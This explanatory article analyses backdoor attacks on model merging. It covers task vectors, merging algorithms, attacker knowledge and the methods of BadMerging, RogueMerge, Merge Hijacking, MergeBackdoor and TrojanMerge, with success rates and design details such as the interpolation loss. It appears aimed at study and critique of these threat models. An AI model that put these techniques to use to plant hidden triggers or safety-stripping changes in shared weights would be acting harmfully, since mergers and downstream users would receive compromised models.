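# What an attacker can know about a model merge: backdoors under unknown partners, coefficients and algorithms

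## How models are merged and what a backdoor is

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks into one network without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys it as a low-compute alternative to retraining and to ensembles, where several models run side by side. In a typical case, one person fine-tunes a public model for mathematics, another fine-tunes the same model for writing code, and both upload the results. A third person, the merger, downloads the two models and adds them together. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model is an uploader, and the other models in the merge are that uploader's partner models. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) presents a free toolkit that does the arithmetic, even on ordinary processors with little memory.

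The person merging models usually knows little about how the uploaders trained them. One of the downloaded models may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the input contains a signal the attacker chose. Whether that behaviour survives depends largely on the arithmetic of the merge, which the person merging the models carries out, not the attacker.

### Task vectors and the merging formula

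The starting point is a base model, the public pre-trained model that all the models in the merge share. Its weights are a long list of numbers, billions of them in a large language model. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data and shifts those numbers, usually by very little. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and what remains is the shift alone, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the task vector:

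$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of the $i$-th fine-tuned model. A merge of $N$ models adds the task vectors back to the base, each multiplied by a number:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \tau_i$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is the merging coefficient. With a single model, the formula returns the fine-tuned model when the coefficient is 1 and the base model when it is 0. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), which presents the first backdoor attack built specifically for merging, expresses six common merging methods in this form, with coefficients between 0 and 1. Some methods use one coefficient per model, and others use a separate one for each layer.

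The formula requires models with the same architecture, because it adds them weight by weight and every weight needs a counterpart in the other models. In standard practice, the models also need the same base. Two networks trained from different random starting points can learn much the same skill but store it in different places, so adding their weights would mix unrelated parts. Models that start from the same pre-trained weights tend to stay close enough together to avoid this. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that such models often appear to lie in a single low-error basin, a region of weight settings where the points between two good models are also good. The paper also reports that fine-tuning with a high learning rate can push a model out of the basin. An uploader who wants their model to be merged therefore has to build on the base that the partners use.

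### A toy merge

In a small example, a base model has only three weights, all equal to 1.0. The merger combines three fine-tuned models by simple averaging, so every coefficient is 1/3.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uploader's task vector | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| First partner's task vector | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Second partner's task vector | 0.0 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
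| Uploader's contribution after multiplying by 1/3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.03 |
| Merged model | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The second weight is 1.9 in the uploader's own model. Averaging reduces the uploader's change from +0.9 to +0.3, and the two partners contribute −0.2 each. The merged weight is therefore 0.9, slightly below the base model's 1.0.

So two things happened to that contribution: the coefficient shrank it and the partners cancelled it. The toy exaggerates the cancelling. When Ilharco and colleagues compared task vectors from different image tasks, they found them close to orthogonal, meaning that a step along one vector is hardly a step along another. If the uploader's vector $\tau_u$ is exactly orthogonal to all the partners' vectors, the share of it left in the merged update is

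$$\frac{\tau_u \cdot \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i}{\lVert \tau_u \rVert^2} = \lambda_u$$

and the partners drop out of the calculation. At a coefficient of 0.3 the merged model has moved 30% of the way along the uploader's direction, whoever else is in the merge. Related tasks break the pattern. The vectors for two digit-recognition tasks and for traffic signs, which also carry digits, overlapped more than the rest. And a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights, so 30% of a task vector can produce much more or much less than 30% of a behaviour.

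### What the merging algorithms do

A merging algorithm is the rule that turns several task vectors into one merged update.

**Simple averaging** takes the mean of the N models' weights, which is the same as giving each task vector the coefficient 1/N. The number of models sets the coefficient, so nobody chooses it. The uploader's +0.9 shrinks to +0.3 with two partners and to +0.09 with nine.

**Task arithmetic** multiplies the sum of the task vectors by one coefficient, often 0.3, however many models there are. The person merging the models chooses the coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept whichever did best on held-out data. Values from 0.3 to 0.5 often did nearly as well as the best value, which varied a good deal from merge to merge.

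**TIES** is meant to keep task vectors from interfering with each other. It trims each vector to its largest entries, chooses the sign (plus or minus) with the larger total for each weight, and combines only the entries with that sign. In the toy merge, if TIES keeps the two largest entries of each vector, the uploader's +0.9 on the second weight is dropped because the partners' −1.2 is larger in size. On the first weight, the uploader's +0.6 is the only entry left after trimming, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The merger still sets the overall coefficient, and versions of TIES differ in what it multiplies. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a model developer's own merging methods, averages the remaining entries, whereas the formula in Zhang and colleagues' *BadMerging* sums them and multiplies by 0.3.

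**DARE** is a step applied to task vectors before another merging algorithm. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, delete a random share $p$ of each task vector's entries and multiply the rest by $1/(1-p)$. This keeps the average of each entry at its original value $\delta$ but adds noise with variance $\delta^2 p/(1-p)$, which is $9\delta^2$ at $p = 0.9$. The noise does little harm when the entries are tiny. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely moved a weight by more than 0.002 in Yu and colleagues' models, and they could delete 90% or even 99% of the entries with little loss. After continued pre-training, the shifts reached about 0.03 and the method failed. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) uses this variance to predict the damage, but the prediction is also inaccurate for large shifts. For R1-Distill, whose task vector is 12% as large as the weights, dropping half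 the entries did 2.1 times the predicted damage.

**DELLA**, introduced in *DELLA-Merging* (Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024), changes the deletion probabilities in DARE. It ranks the entries by size, gives the smaller ones a higher chance of deletion and, like DARE, scales up those that remain. Merging a chat model, a mathematics model and a code model this way scored 1.2 points above DARE on average, and 11.1 points above task arithmetic with no deletion.

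DARE and DELLA don't set the coefficients, which come from the combining rule applied afterward. The documentation of PaddlePaddle, a machine-learning library, describes merge options that pair a deletion step (none, TIES-style trimming, DARE or DELLA) with a combining rule (linear or TIES). For linear merging, the user can supply a list of weights.

With the last two algorithms, data take over the merger's job of choosing coefficients. **RegMean**, from Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, looks for merged weights whose outputs stay as close as possible to those of each original model on that model's own data. For a single linear layer the problem has an exact solution:

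$$W_{\text{merged}} = \Big(\sum_i X_i^\top X_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i X_i^\top X_i W_i$$

where $W_i$ is the layer's weight matrix in model $i$ and $X_i$ holds the inputs that reach the layer when model $i$ processes its training data. With only one weight this is a weighted average, and each model counts in proportion to the sum of its squared inputs. If those sums are 1 for the uploader's model and 4 and 5 for the partners, the uploader's coefficient is 0.1. If all the models see the same inputs, RegMean turns into simple averaging. The merger never needs the training data, only the matrices $X_i^\top X_i$, which in Jin and colleagues' design the people who release the models can publish alongside them.

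**AdaMerging** learns its coefficients from unlabelled examples of the tasks that the merged model will face. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that decisive predictions tend to be accurate, so AdaMerging adjusts the coefficients to make the merged model's predictions as decisive as possible (that is, to minimise their entropy). One version learns a coefficient per model. On eight image tasks, these ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, so one contributor's vector was weighted nearly three times as heavily as another's. The other version learns a coefficient for every layer of every model, and these were generally smaller for early layers than for late ones.

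Yang and colleagues compared most of these algorithms on those eight tasks, with a small version of the image model CLIP as the base:

| Merging algorithm | What sets the coefficients | Average accuracy, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple averaging | The number of models | 65.8 |
| Task arithmetic | The merger | 69.1 |
| TIES | The merger | 72.4 |
| RegMean | Statistics of the layers' inputs | 71.8 |
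| AdaMerging, one coefficient per model | Learning on unlabelled examples | 71.1 |
| AdaMerging, one coefficient per layer | Learning on unlabelled examples | 80.1 |

The base model averages 48.0% on these tasks and the eight separate fine-tuned models average 90.5%, a gain of 42.5 points. Task arithmetic keeps about half of that gain and layer-by-layer AdaMerging about three quarters, so merging weakens legitimate skills too. *MAGIC* (2025) attributes part of the loss to magnitudes, which differ strongly between merged and specialised models, and reports an 8% improvement on the language model Llama-2 from correcting them after the merge.

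This list is not complete. For example, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tests a newer family of "subspace" methods alongside variants of task arithmetic.

### Backdoors, and why an upload is only an ingredient

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern in a picture or a word in a prompt. In an image classifier, the hidden behaviour is usually a wrong label. In one *BadMerging* scenario, a model labels ordinary traffic signs correctly but labels any sign bearing the trigger as a stop sign. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, defines a backdoor in a language model as a specific harmful output that appears whenever the trigger is in the prompt, while the model answers clean prompts normally.

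Researchers evaluate a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 900 of 1,000 triggered pictures get the attacker's label, the rate is 90%. Utility is how well the model does its ordinary work on clean inputs. The attacker also needs high utility, because nobody would download a model that works poorly, and a merged model that had lost its skills would probably never reach users.

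With an ordinary backdoored model, the victim downloads a set of weights and runs exactly those weights. The attacker can measure the success rate at home before publishing, and the same rate will hold for the victim as long as the inputs are similar. A merge removes that assurance. Written from the uploader's side, the formula is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_u \tau_u + \sum_{j \neq u} \lambda_j \tau_j$$

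and the uploader controls $\tau_u$ and nothing else. The merger decides the rest, usually without the uploader knowing the partners, the coefficients or the algorithm, which together make up the merging configuration. There are now two attack success rates, one for the uploaded model and one for the merged model, and only the second matters to the attacker.

A backdoor may fail in a merge even when part of the uploader's change remains, because it may need that change to exceed a threshold. Suppose that in the toy merge the hidden behaviour appears only when the second weight is above 1.5. The uploader's own model, at 1.9, shows it every time. Ignoring the partners' changes, the weight in a merge is $1 + 0.9\lambda_u$, which passes 1.5 only if the coefficient is above about 0.56. At the usual 0.3, the weight is 1.27 and the attack success rate falls from 100% to zero, although 30% of the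 uploader's change is still there. Real backdoors are spread over far more than one weight, so such a sharp threshold is unlikely. Even so, *BadMerging* (Zhang et al.) reports that existing backdoor attacks that worked on a single model all fell below a 20% success rate once that model was merged, and attributes the failure to small coefficients.

The uploader's legitimate skill is in the same task vector as any backdoor, so the merge coefficient multiplies both. If someone merging the models finds the skill too weak and raises the coefficient, they also strengthen everything else in the vector.

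## What the uploader knows and does not know

An uploader has to finish their model before the merger starts work. At that point they know some of the factors that will determine the attack success rate, can make a fair guess at others, and cannot find out the rest.

Four papers describe an attacker in this position, who contributes one model and leaves the merging to someone else. *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues) attacks merged image classifiers. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the same setting for an attacker with only enough computing power for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *RogueMerge* (Zhang and colleagues) attack merged language models. *RogueMerge* covers backdoors and three other attacks, including jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse).

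### An inventory

The base model is public, so the uploader has all its weights. They choose their own task, data and training method, and can test their finished model as often as they like. They can also download other people's models and run trial merges, but the actual merge may use different models, coefficients or algorithms.

The largest unknown is the merging configuration, including the number of partners and their tasks. Its parts depend on each other, so learning one may not help much. An uploader who learned that the merger would use simple averaging would still need the number of partners to work out the coefficient. With AdaMerging, they would need the partners themselves and the merger's own examples.

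An attacker cannot even verify which checkpoint (saved version of the weights) of the base model the victim uses, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *RogueMerge*. Popular models circulate in several versions, and the partners may come from a copy that somebody trained further. *RogueMerge* tested one such mismatch, with an attack built on the original Llama-3-8B and partners fine-tuned from a version with additional pre-training. The backdoor's success rate was 84.3%, compared with 99.3% when the checkpoints matched. Jailbreaking hardly changed, at 71.5% with the mismatch and 69.8% without it. The test covered only one alternative checkpoint and one merging algorithm, task arithmetic, so it does not show how a more distant checkpoint would affect the attack.

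Whoever merges the models may also train the weights further, before or after merging. In *RogueMerge*, fine-tuning the attacker's model on clean instruction data before the merge reduced jailbreaking success from 69.8% to 58.3%, but backdoor success only from 99.3% to 98.3%. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned after the merge on only 300 clean examples, 100 from each of three tasks, and backdoor success stayed at 100%. They also argue that people who merge models do not usually fine-tune the result, in which case this unknown would seldom matter.

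Finally, the uploader does not know whether anyone will choose the model at all. If a merger picks it with probability $q$, and the attack success rate in merges that contain it is $s$, then the chance that an attack input works on that merger's model is

$$q \times s$$

All four papers measure $s$. For $q$, they offer reasons for the attacker to be optimistic. *BadMerging* notes that the uploader can advertise the best accuracy on a task, and *RogueMerge* that the uploader can pick a popular task. Yin and colleagues assume that the uploaded model will end up in a merge. A success rate of 95% therefore applies only once the merger has chosen to include the attacker's model.

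### Four threat models compared

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. The four papers compare as follows on what the attacker knows.

| | BadMerging (2024) | LoBAM (2024) | Merge Hijacking (2025) | RogueMerge (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Known | Known | Known in full | Known, though the victim's exact checkpoint is not |
| Attacker's own data | One task's dataset | One task's dataset | One task's dataset | One task's dataset |
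| Further data | A few images of the target class, for off-task attacks | A few images of the target class, for off-task attacks | A mixture of public datasets | A small set of public attack examples |
| Number of partners | Not mentioned separately | Not mentioned separately | Unknown | Unknown |
| Partners themselves | Tasks unknown | Models and training data unknown | Tasks unknown | Tasks, data and task vectors unknown |
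| Coefficients | Unknown | Not mentioned | Unknown | Unknown, but drawn from a common range during training |
| Algorithm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An on-task attack targets the task that the uploader's model was trained for, and an off-task attack targets a task that a partner contributes. This distinction explains the third row, because an off-task attacker needs at least a little information about the partner's task.

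Papers on attacks agree closely about what the uploader knows, and work on defences makes similar assumptions. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), for example, assumes an adversary who controls a single task and has no direct access to the other tasks or to the merging process.

### What "no knowledge" leaves in

The attacks rely on a good deal of information that doesn't count as knowledge of the merge, even though a quick reading of the table suggests that the attacker knows almost nothing.

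Suppose the attacker wants the merged model to misclassify images as stop signs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker needs a few images of stop signs, the target class, but no other images from the traffic-sign task and no list of its other classes. The attacker knows nothing about the individual partners, but still has to guess a class that at least one of their tasks will contain. If no partner's task includes stop signs, the off-task attack has no target.

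An attacker learns more from the shared base model than from the images. *BadMerging* and *LoBAM* work with CLIP-like models, which classify a picture by comparing it with the written names of the classes. The model's text encoder turns each name into a list of numbers. By common practice, everyone who fine-tunes such a model leaves the text encoder unchanged. An attacker therefore knows exactly how the merged model will represent the words "stop sign" without seeing the merged model or any of the partner models. Zhang and colleagues say this is why an off-task attack is possible.

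Language models have no such fixed list of class names, which removes an unknown for the attacker. Yuan and colleagues observe that a generative model can produce the same fixed text whatever the task, so the attacker doesn't have to worry about which labels a partner's task allows, as they would with a classifier.

The attacker can guess the coefficient from convention, but the guess depends on the merger following it. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues sample the coefficient from "a common range" during training and call this an optional heuristic. Their tests then vary the uploader's coefficient from 0.25 to 0.4. They exclude values such as 0.1 as rarely used, because a model with so small a coefficient contributes too little to its own task. That's plausible for task arithmetic, but simple averaging of ten models gives each a coefficient of 0.1, and the learned coefficients that Yang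 and colleagues reported for AdaMerging went down to 0.14.

Researchers choose an attack's settings, such as how strongly to emphasise the backdoor, by looking at results, a source of information that none of the threat models lists. Yuan and colleagues compare several strengths on a three-model merge and find the best balance at their default, which they also use in their main results on that same merge. *RogueMerge* also tunes two settings, according to how sensitive each attack is to them. It adds that success levels off beyond a certain point, so that an attacker could choose a safe value without feedback from the victim. This may well be right, but a real uploader would have to establish it through trial merges that resemble the victim's.

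### Three ways to treat an unknown

However little the uploader knows, training needs something definite to aim at. Let $c$ stand for a merging configuration, and let $\theta(\tau_u, c)$ be the merged weights that result from the uploader's task vector $\tau_u$ under that configuration. The attack loss $L$ is a number that is low when a model does what the attacker wants on attack inputs. (Real attacks add a second term for ordinary usefulness, which the formulas below leave out.)

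The simplest approach is to guess one configuration $c_0$ and train for it:

$$\min_{\tau_u} \; L\big(\theta(\tau_u, c_0)\big)$$

An ordinary backdoor, built without merging in mind, is a special case in which the attacker implicitly assumes that the model will have no merge partners and a coefficient of 1.

An uploader with some idea of how often each configuration occurs can instead minimise the average loss over a probability distribution $p$:

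$$\min_{\tau_u} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\Big[L\big(\theta(\tau_u, c)\big)\Big]$$

Or the uploader can name a set $S$ of configurations and prepare for the worst one in it:

$$\min_{\tau_u} \; \max_{c \in S} \; L\big(\theta(\tau_u, c)\big)$$

The toy merge shows how much the answers can differ. The hidden behaviour needed one weight to rise from 1.0 to above 1.5, so if the partners leave that weight alone, the uploader's change multiplied by the coefficient has to exceed 0.5. Suppose that 10% of mergers use a coefficient of 0.1, 60% use 0.3 and 30% use 0.5, and that every unit of change to the weight lowers the uploaded model's usefulness by 10 points.

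| Change to the weight (just over) | Smallest coefficient at which it works | Share of merges in which it works | Usefulness lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 5 points |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 30% | 10 points |
| 1.67 | 0.3 | 90% | 17 points |
| 5.0 | 0.1 | 100% | 50 points |

The first row is the ordinary backdoor, which works perfectly on the uploader's own machine but in none of the merges. An uploader who averages over the coefficients, and who values a point of usefulness the same as a percentage point of success, chooses the third row and gives up on the 10% of mergers who use a coefficient of 0.1. An uploader who prepares for the worst of the three coefficients chooses the last row, which has three times the change and half the usefulness, and a model that damaged might attract no mergers.

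The three approaches also require different knowledge. A guess requires one value, an average requires a distribution, and the worst case requires only the set $S$. The largest loss in $S$ is at least as large as the average loss under any distribution over $S$, so an uploader who does well in the worst case does not have to know which configurations are common. But this guarantee holds only within $S$, and $S$ can't include every merge. It has to leave out a coefficient of zero, for example, because then nothing of the uploaded model reaches the merge and the choice of $\tau_u$ makes no difference. So "no knowledge of the merge" can only mean assuming some family of merges and not knowing which member will occur.

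An attack can handle the unknown coefficient and the unknown partners differently. *BadMerging* averages over a stand-in for the coefficient and guesses the partners by using the base model in their place. *RogueMerge* averages over the coefficient and assumes the worst case for the partners' combined effect, within a bound.

### Did earlier attacks assume a known merge?

*RogueMerge* comes with a meta-review in which the programme committee of the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy explains why it accepted the paper. The committee writes that existing poisoning attacks on merging "assume known merging configurations" and credits *RogueMerge* with removing this limitation.

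This is wrong as a statement about threat models. In *BadMerging*, published two years earlier, Zhang and colleagues specify an attacker "without any knowledge of other tasks, merging algorithms, or merging coefficients". Yuan and colleagues specify an attacker who lacks the same knowledge and also doesn't know the number of partners. In its own summary, a few paragraphs before the claim, the committee attributes the failure of earlier attacks on language models partly to unknown merging configurations, which is hard to reconcile with those attacks having assumed known ones.

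What a paper assumes about the attacker can differ from what its method optimises for and from what its experiments vary. For example, an attacker may know nothing about the merge coefficient and still train as if it were fixed.

| Attack | Coefficient during training | Partners during training | What the tests vary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadMerging | Average over a range | None: the base model stands in for them | Algorithm; number and mix of partners; model size |
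| LoBAM | BadMerging's objective, then one fixed amplification | As in BadMerging | Algorithm; mix of partners |
| Merge Hijacking | One fixed amplification | None: assumed orthogonal to the backdoor | Algorithm; number of partners; uploader's coefficient; base model |
| RogueMerge | Average over a range | Worst case within a bound | Algorithm; number and mix of partners; all coefficients; checkpoint; base model |

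The middle columns partly support the committee's point. *Merge Hijacking* fixes a single strength in advance and relies on it being enough. Zhang and colleagues make this narrower criticism in the body of *RogueMerge*, objecting that earlier methods compute a fixed attack vector in isolation and do not optimise it across merging settings. Even that description doesn't fit *BadMerging* very well, because its training covers a range of coefficient-like values. None of the four methods trains over a range of merging algorithms. Even *RogueMerge*, the newest attack, trains only with the basic weighted sum and relies on the result carrying over to the other algorithms.

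The experiments do not settle how much *RogueMerge*'s treatment of uncertainty improves on *BadMerging*'s, because *RogueMerge* leaves *BadMerging* out of its comparison on the grounds that the mechanism does not suit generative models. The exclusion is fair, since Yuan and colleagues had tried *BadMerging* on language models and it scored 0% both before and after merging. The baselines are therefore plain fine-tuning and two attacks that amplify a fixed vector. Beating them shows the value, on language models, of training for many merges rather than one, but it does not show that *RogueMerge* was the first to do so.

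Results for one of those baselines, *Merge Hijacking*, also differ widely between papers. Yuan and colleagues report a 100% success rate on Llama-3-8B with task arithmetic, while *RogueMerge* reports 0% for the same attack, base model and algorithm. The attacker knew equally little about the merge in both papers, but the merges differed. Yuan and colleagues merged models for three short classification tasks, each trained on 500 examples. *RogueMerge* combined models for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine, each trained on 20,000 examples. *RogueMerge* also had to rebuild the attack with different data. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences. Whatever the cause, a paper can honestly state that its attacker knows nothing about the merge and still test only merges that happen to suit the attack.

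### Federated learning, where the attacker can watch

Before model merging became popular, researchers studied a related problem in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on private data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates into a new version. A malicious participant can hide a backdoor in their updates, much as a malicious uploader can hide one in a task vector.

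The averaging step looks like a merge, but the attacker sees far more of it. If $\theta^{(t)}$ is the shared model in round $t$, $u_i^{(t)}$ the update from participant $i$ and $w_i$ its weight in the average, then

$$\theta^{(t+1)} - \theta^{(t)} = \sum_i w_i u_i^{(t)}$$

Participants receive both versions of the model, so the attacker can compute the left-hand side. An attacker who also knows their own weight can subtract their own part to get the combined effect of the other participants. In a merge, this corresponds to the partners' total contribution, which an uploader has to guess or bound. The attacker can also check whether the backdoor survived the last round and send a corrected update in the next.

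Zhang and colleagues draw this contrast in *BadMerging*. They conclude that planting a backdoor is easy in federated learning because attackers have access to the task space and to honest participants' gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights). In the standard design, a participant sees only the sum of the updates, but the sum is enough for the subtraction above.

A merge normally happens once. If the merger publishes the result, the uploader can download it and check whether the backdoor survived, but only after the merge is over. They could then upload an improved version, but nobody has to merge again. Success rates from federated learning, where an attacker may have many rounds to adjust, are therefore a poor guide to merging, even when the arithmetic of a single round is the same.

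### Attackers with several uploads

An attacker can also reduce the uncertainty by supplying some of the partners. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeBackdoor, an attack in which several models that look harmless become a backdoored model when someone merges them. Each model's attack success rate is at the level of random guessing before the merge, but the merged model's rate can reach nearly 100%. The tests cover image models, the text classifier BERT and language models, on 12 datasets in all.

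This attacker produces the models together, and so knows the weights of the most important partners. In a presentation, Wang and colleagues describe training the models jointly against a simulated merge. Other unknowns remain, and the team tested several of them by using different weightings, TIES, DARE, and merges with additional models. Those additional models are clean, according to the team's published instructions for reproducing the work. The team reports in its slides that the attack stays effective in these larger merges. When the merging settings change, it reports that the success rate stays high where the merged model also keeps its normal performance.

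*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction with an attack called TrojanMerge. The attack aims to make the merged model answer harmful requests in general, and it isn't a backdoor because it needs no trigger. The attacker modifies both models in a two-model merge, so neither partner is unknown. The design also assumes that the merge weights them equally. On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, merges of the modified models gave harmful answers 71.9% to 85.4% of the time, depending on the model family, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the originals.

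These figures are weaker than they look for two reasons. Where a merging method left settings open, Li and colleagues searched for the combination that produced the most harmful answers, so the figures reflect the attack's best case rather than its worst. The modified models are also less safe before merging than the paper suggests. It describes their safety as comparable to that of the originals, but modification raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.1% to 26.3% in one Llama 2 model and from 1.0% to 23.3% in one Llama 3 model. Anyone who compared them with the originals would have grounds for suspicion before merging.

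Attackers who supply several models have more certainty about the merge, but they need the merger to pick every model in the set and combine them in the same merge, whereas a lone uploader needs only one model to be picked. If a merger chose each of two models independently with a probability of 10%, it would choose both 1% of the time. An attacker could improve those odds by advertising the two as complementary, but neither paper measures how often real mergers would take the pair.

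## When the merging coefficient is unknown

*BadMerging* attributes the failure of ordinary backdoors in merged models to small coefficients. Attackers have two known responses. They can make the backdoor work at coefficients of both 0 and 1 and hope that it also works in between, or they can make it strong enough to work even at a small coefficient.

### How an ordinary backdoor fades

Zhang and colleagues merged six image classifiers built on ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. The attacker supplied the model for CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 everyday classes. Honest contributors supplied models for cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The merge used task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3. They tested four existing attacks, all designed for a victim who runs the downloaded model unchanged, then repeated the test with ImageNet100, another photograph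 collection, as the attacker's task.

| Attack | Success on the uploaded CIFAR100 model, % | Success after the merge, % | Success after the merge with ImageNet100 as the attacker's task, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| LabelConsistent | 89.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.9 | 25.1 |

The paper's summary figure of below 20% is slightly too low, since Dynamic Backdoor exceeds 20% in this table and reaches 28.3% when AdaMerging sets the coefficients. But an attack that always worked before the merge fails most of the time afterwards.

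The way CLIP-like models compare pictures with class names explains why. The score for a class is the inner product of two lists of numbers, one for the picture (its features) and one for the class name. Take a picture of a dog that carries the trigger, and let the lead $m$ be the attacker's target class's score minus the score for "dog". The attack can succeed only if $m$ is positive. Call the lead $m_0$ when the uploader's coefficient is 0 and $m_1$ when it is 1. If the picture's features move in a straight line as the coefficient $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, then so does the lead, because the score is linear in the features:

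$$m(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,m_0 + \lambda\, m_1$$

An ordinary backdoor makes $m_1$ positive but doesn't change $m_0$. Without any contribution from the upload, the model classifies the picture by its content as "dog", so $m_0$ is negative. Suppose $m_0 = -1$ and $m_1 = 1$. The lead is then zero at a coefficient of 0.5 and −0.4 at 0.3, where the attack fails. To succeed at 0.3, the attack would need an $m_1$ above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Ordinary backdoor training does little to produce such a wide lead, because a narrow one already gives a 100% success rate on the uploaded model.

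Real networks fit this description only roughly, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted the features of triggered pictures at different coefficients. At a coefficient of 1, the features form a tight cluster inside the target class's region. As the coefficient falls, each picture's features move out of the cluster along a fairly steady path, and at 0 they are scattered according to what the pictures show.

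### Covering both ends of the range

The formula for the lead also suggests the remedy that BadMerging uses. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are both positive, the lead is positive at every coefficient between 0 and 1, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the merger will choose.

Making $m_1$ positive is the same task as planting an ordinary backdoor. When the uploader's coefficient is 1, the merged model also contains the partners' task vectors, but nobody trained those on the trigger. Zhang and colleagues argue that they therefore have little effect on triggered pictures, so the attacker can use the uploaded model as a substitute for the merged one.

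When the coefficient is 0, the merged model consists of the base model and the partners, with nothing from the attacker. To make $m_0$ positive, the attacker must find a trigger that pushes images towards the target class in a model without a backdoor. The attacker doesn't have the partners, so BadMerging looks for a trigger that works on the base model alone and relies on the partners not changing its effect much.

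In practice, some triggered pictures reached the target class at coefficients of 0 and 1 but left it at 0.3, so success at both ends wasn't enough. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a non-linear boundary around the target class, which is hard to reconcile with their own scoring rule. Under that rule, the target class's lead over any rival is a linear function of the features, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. The target region therefore contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and a picture that starts and ends there but leaves on the way must have followed a curved path. Curved paths are expected, because a network's features are not a linear function of its weights. The attacker also has the starting point slightly wrong, since the real path begins at the base model plus the partners.

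To deal with these failures, BadMerging replaces the usual training loss with an interpolation loss. It blends a triggered image's features from the base model with those from the attacker's model, in varying proportions, and trains the attacker's model until the blends are also classified as the target class.

The interpolation loss is better explained as a way to widen the target class's lead than as a way to keep a straight path inside the target region. If two sets of features both belong to the target class, a blend of them does too, for the geometric reason above. But if the trigger misses on the base model by $m_0 = -1$, a blend with 30% of the attacker's features reaches the target class only if $m_1$ is above 2.33, and ordinary training has no reason to produce a lead that large. If the trigger does work on the base model, the loss still falls as $m_1$ grows, and the extra lead leaves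 room for the path to bend.

The interpolation loss beat the ordinary loss on every CLIP version that Zhang and colleagues tested. The gap was widest on the largest, ViT-L/14, where the interpolation loss kept attack success at around 90% and the ordinary loss fell well below that.

The two-endpoint argument applies to models on the path traced by varying a single coefficient from 0 to 1. A merger who gives each layer its own coefficient, as one version of AdaMerging does, produces a model that isn't on that path. The attack still scored 99.5% with AdaMerging in experiments, but the argument doesn't predict that result.

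### What each half contributes

Zhang and colleagues also tested the optimised trigger and the interpolation loss separately, in the same six-model merges.

| Version of the attack | Success on the uploaded CIFAR100 model, % | Success after the merge, % | Success after the merge with ImageNet100 as the attacker's task, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised trigger only | 0.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Interpolation loss only | 100 | 21.8 | 6.0 |
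| Both | 100 | 98.1 | 99.98 |

With CIFAR100, the two halves add up to 40% when used separately and reach 98% when used together. This fits the formula for the lead, in which either half alone leaves the lead negative at one end of the range. The attack also barely lowered accuracy on clean pictures. The backdoored merge averaged 76.39% across its six tasks, compared with 76.51% for a merge of models without backdoors.

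The half that works at a coefficient of 0 is an adversarial pattern, an input designed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. It is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because the uploaded weights contribute nothing at that coefficient. The model it fools is the public base model, so anyone could look for such a pattern without uploading anything.

How well the trigger works alone depends heavily on which models are merged. When Zhang and colleagues merged only the five honest models, with no CIFAR100 model among them, the trigger sent 96.4% of CIFAR100 pictures to the target class. In the ablation above, the trigger alone sent 18.2% there. The difference is that the ablation's merge included a CIFAR100 model without a backdoor. When that model was tested by itself, the trigger sent only 0.5% of pictures to the target class.

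| Weight of the clean CIFAR100 model | Success of the trigger alone, % |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (only the five other models) | 96.4 |
| 0.3 (all six models) | 18.2 |
| 1 (the CIFAR100 model by itself) | 0.5 |

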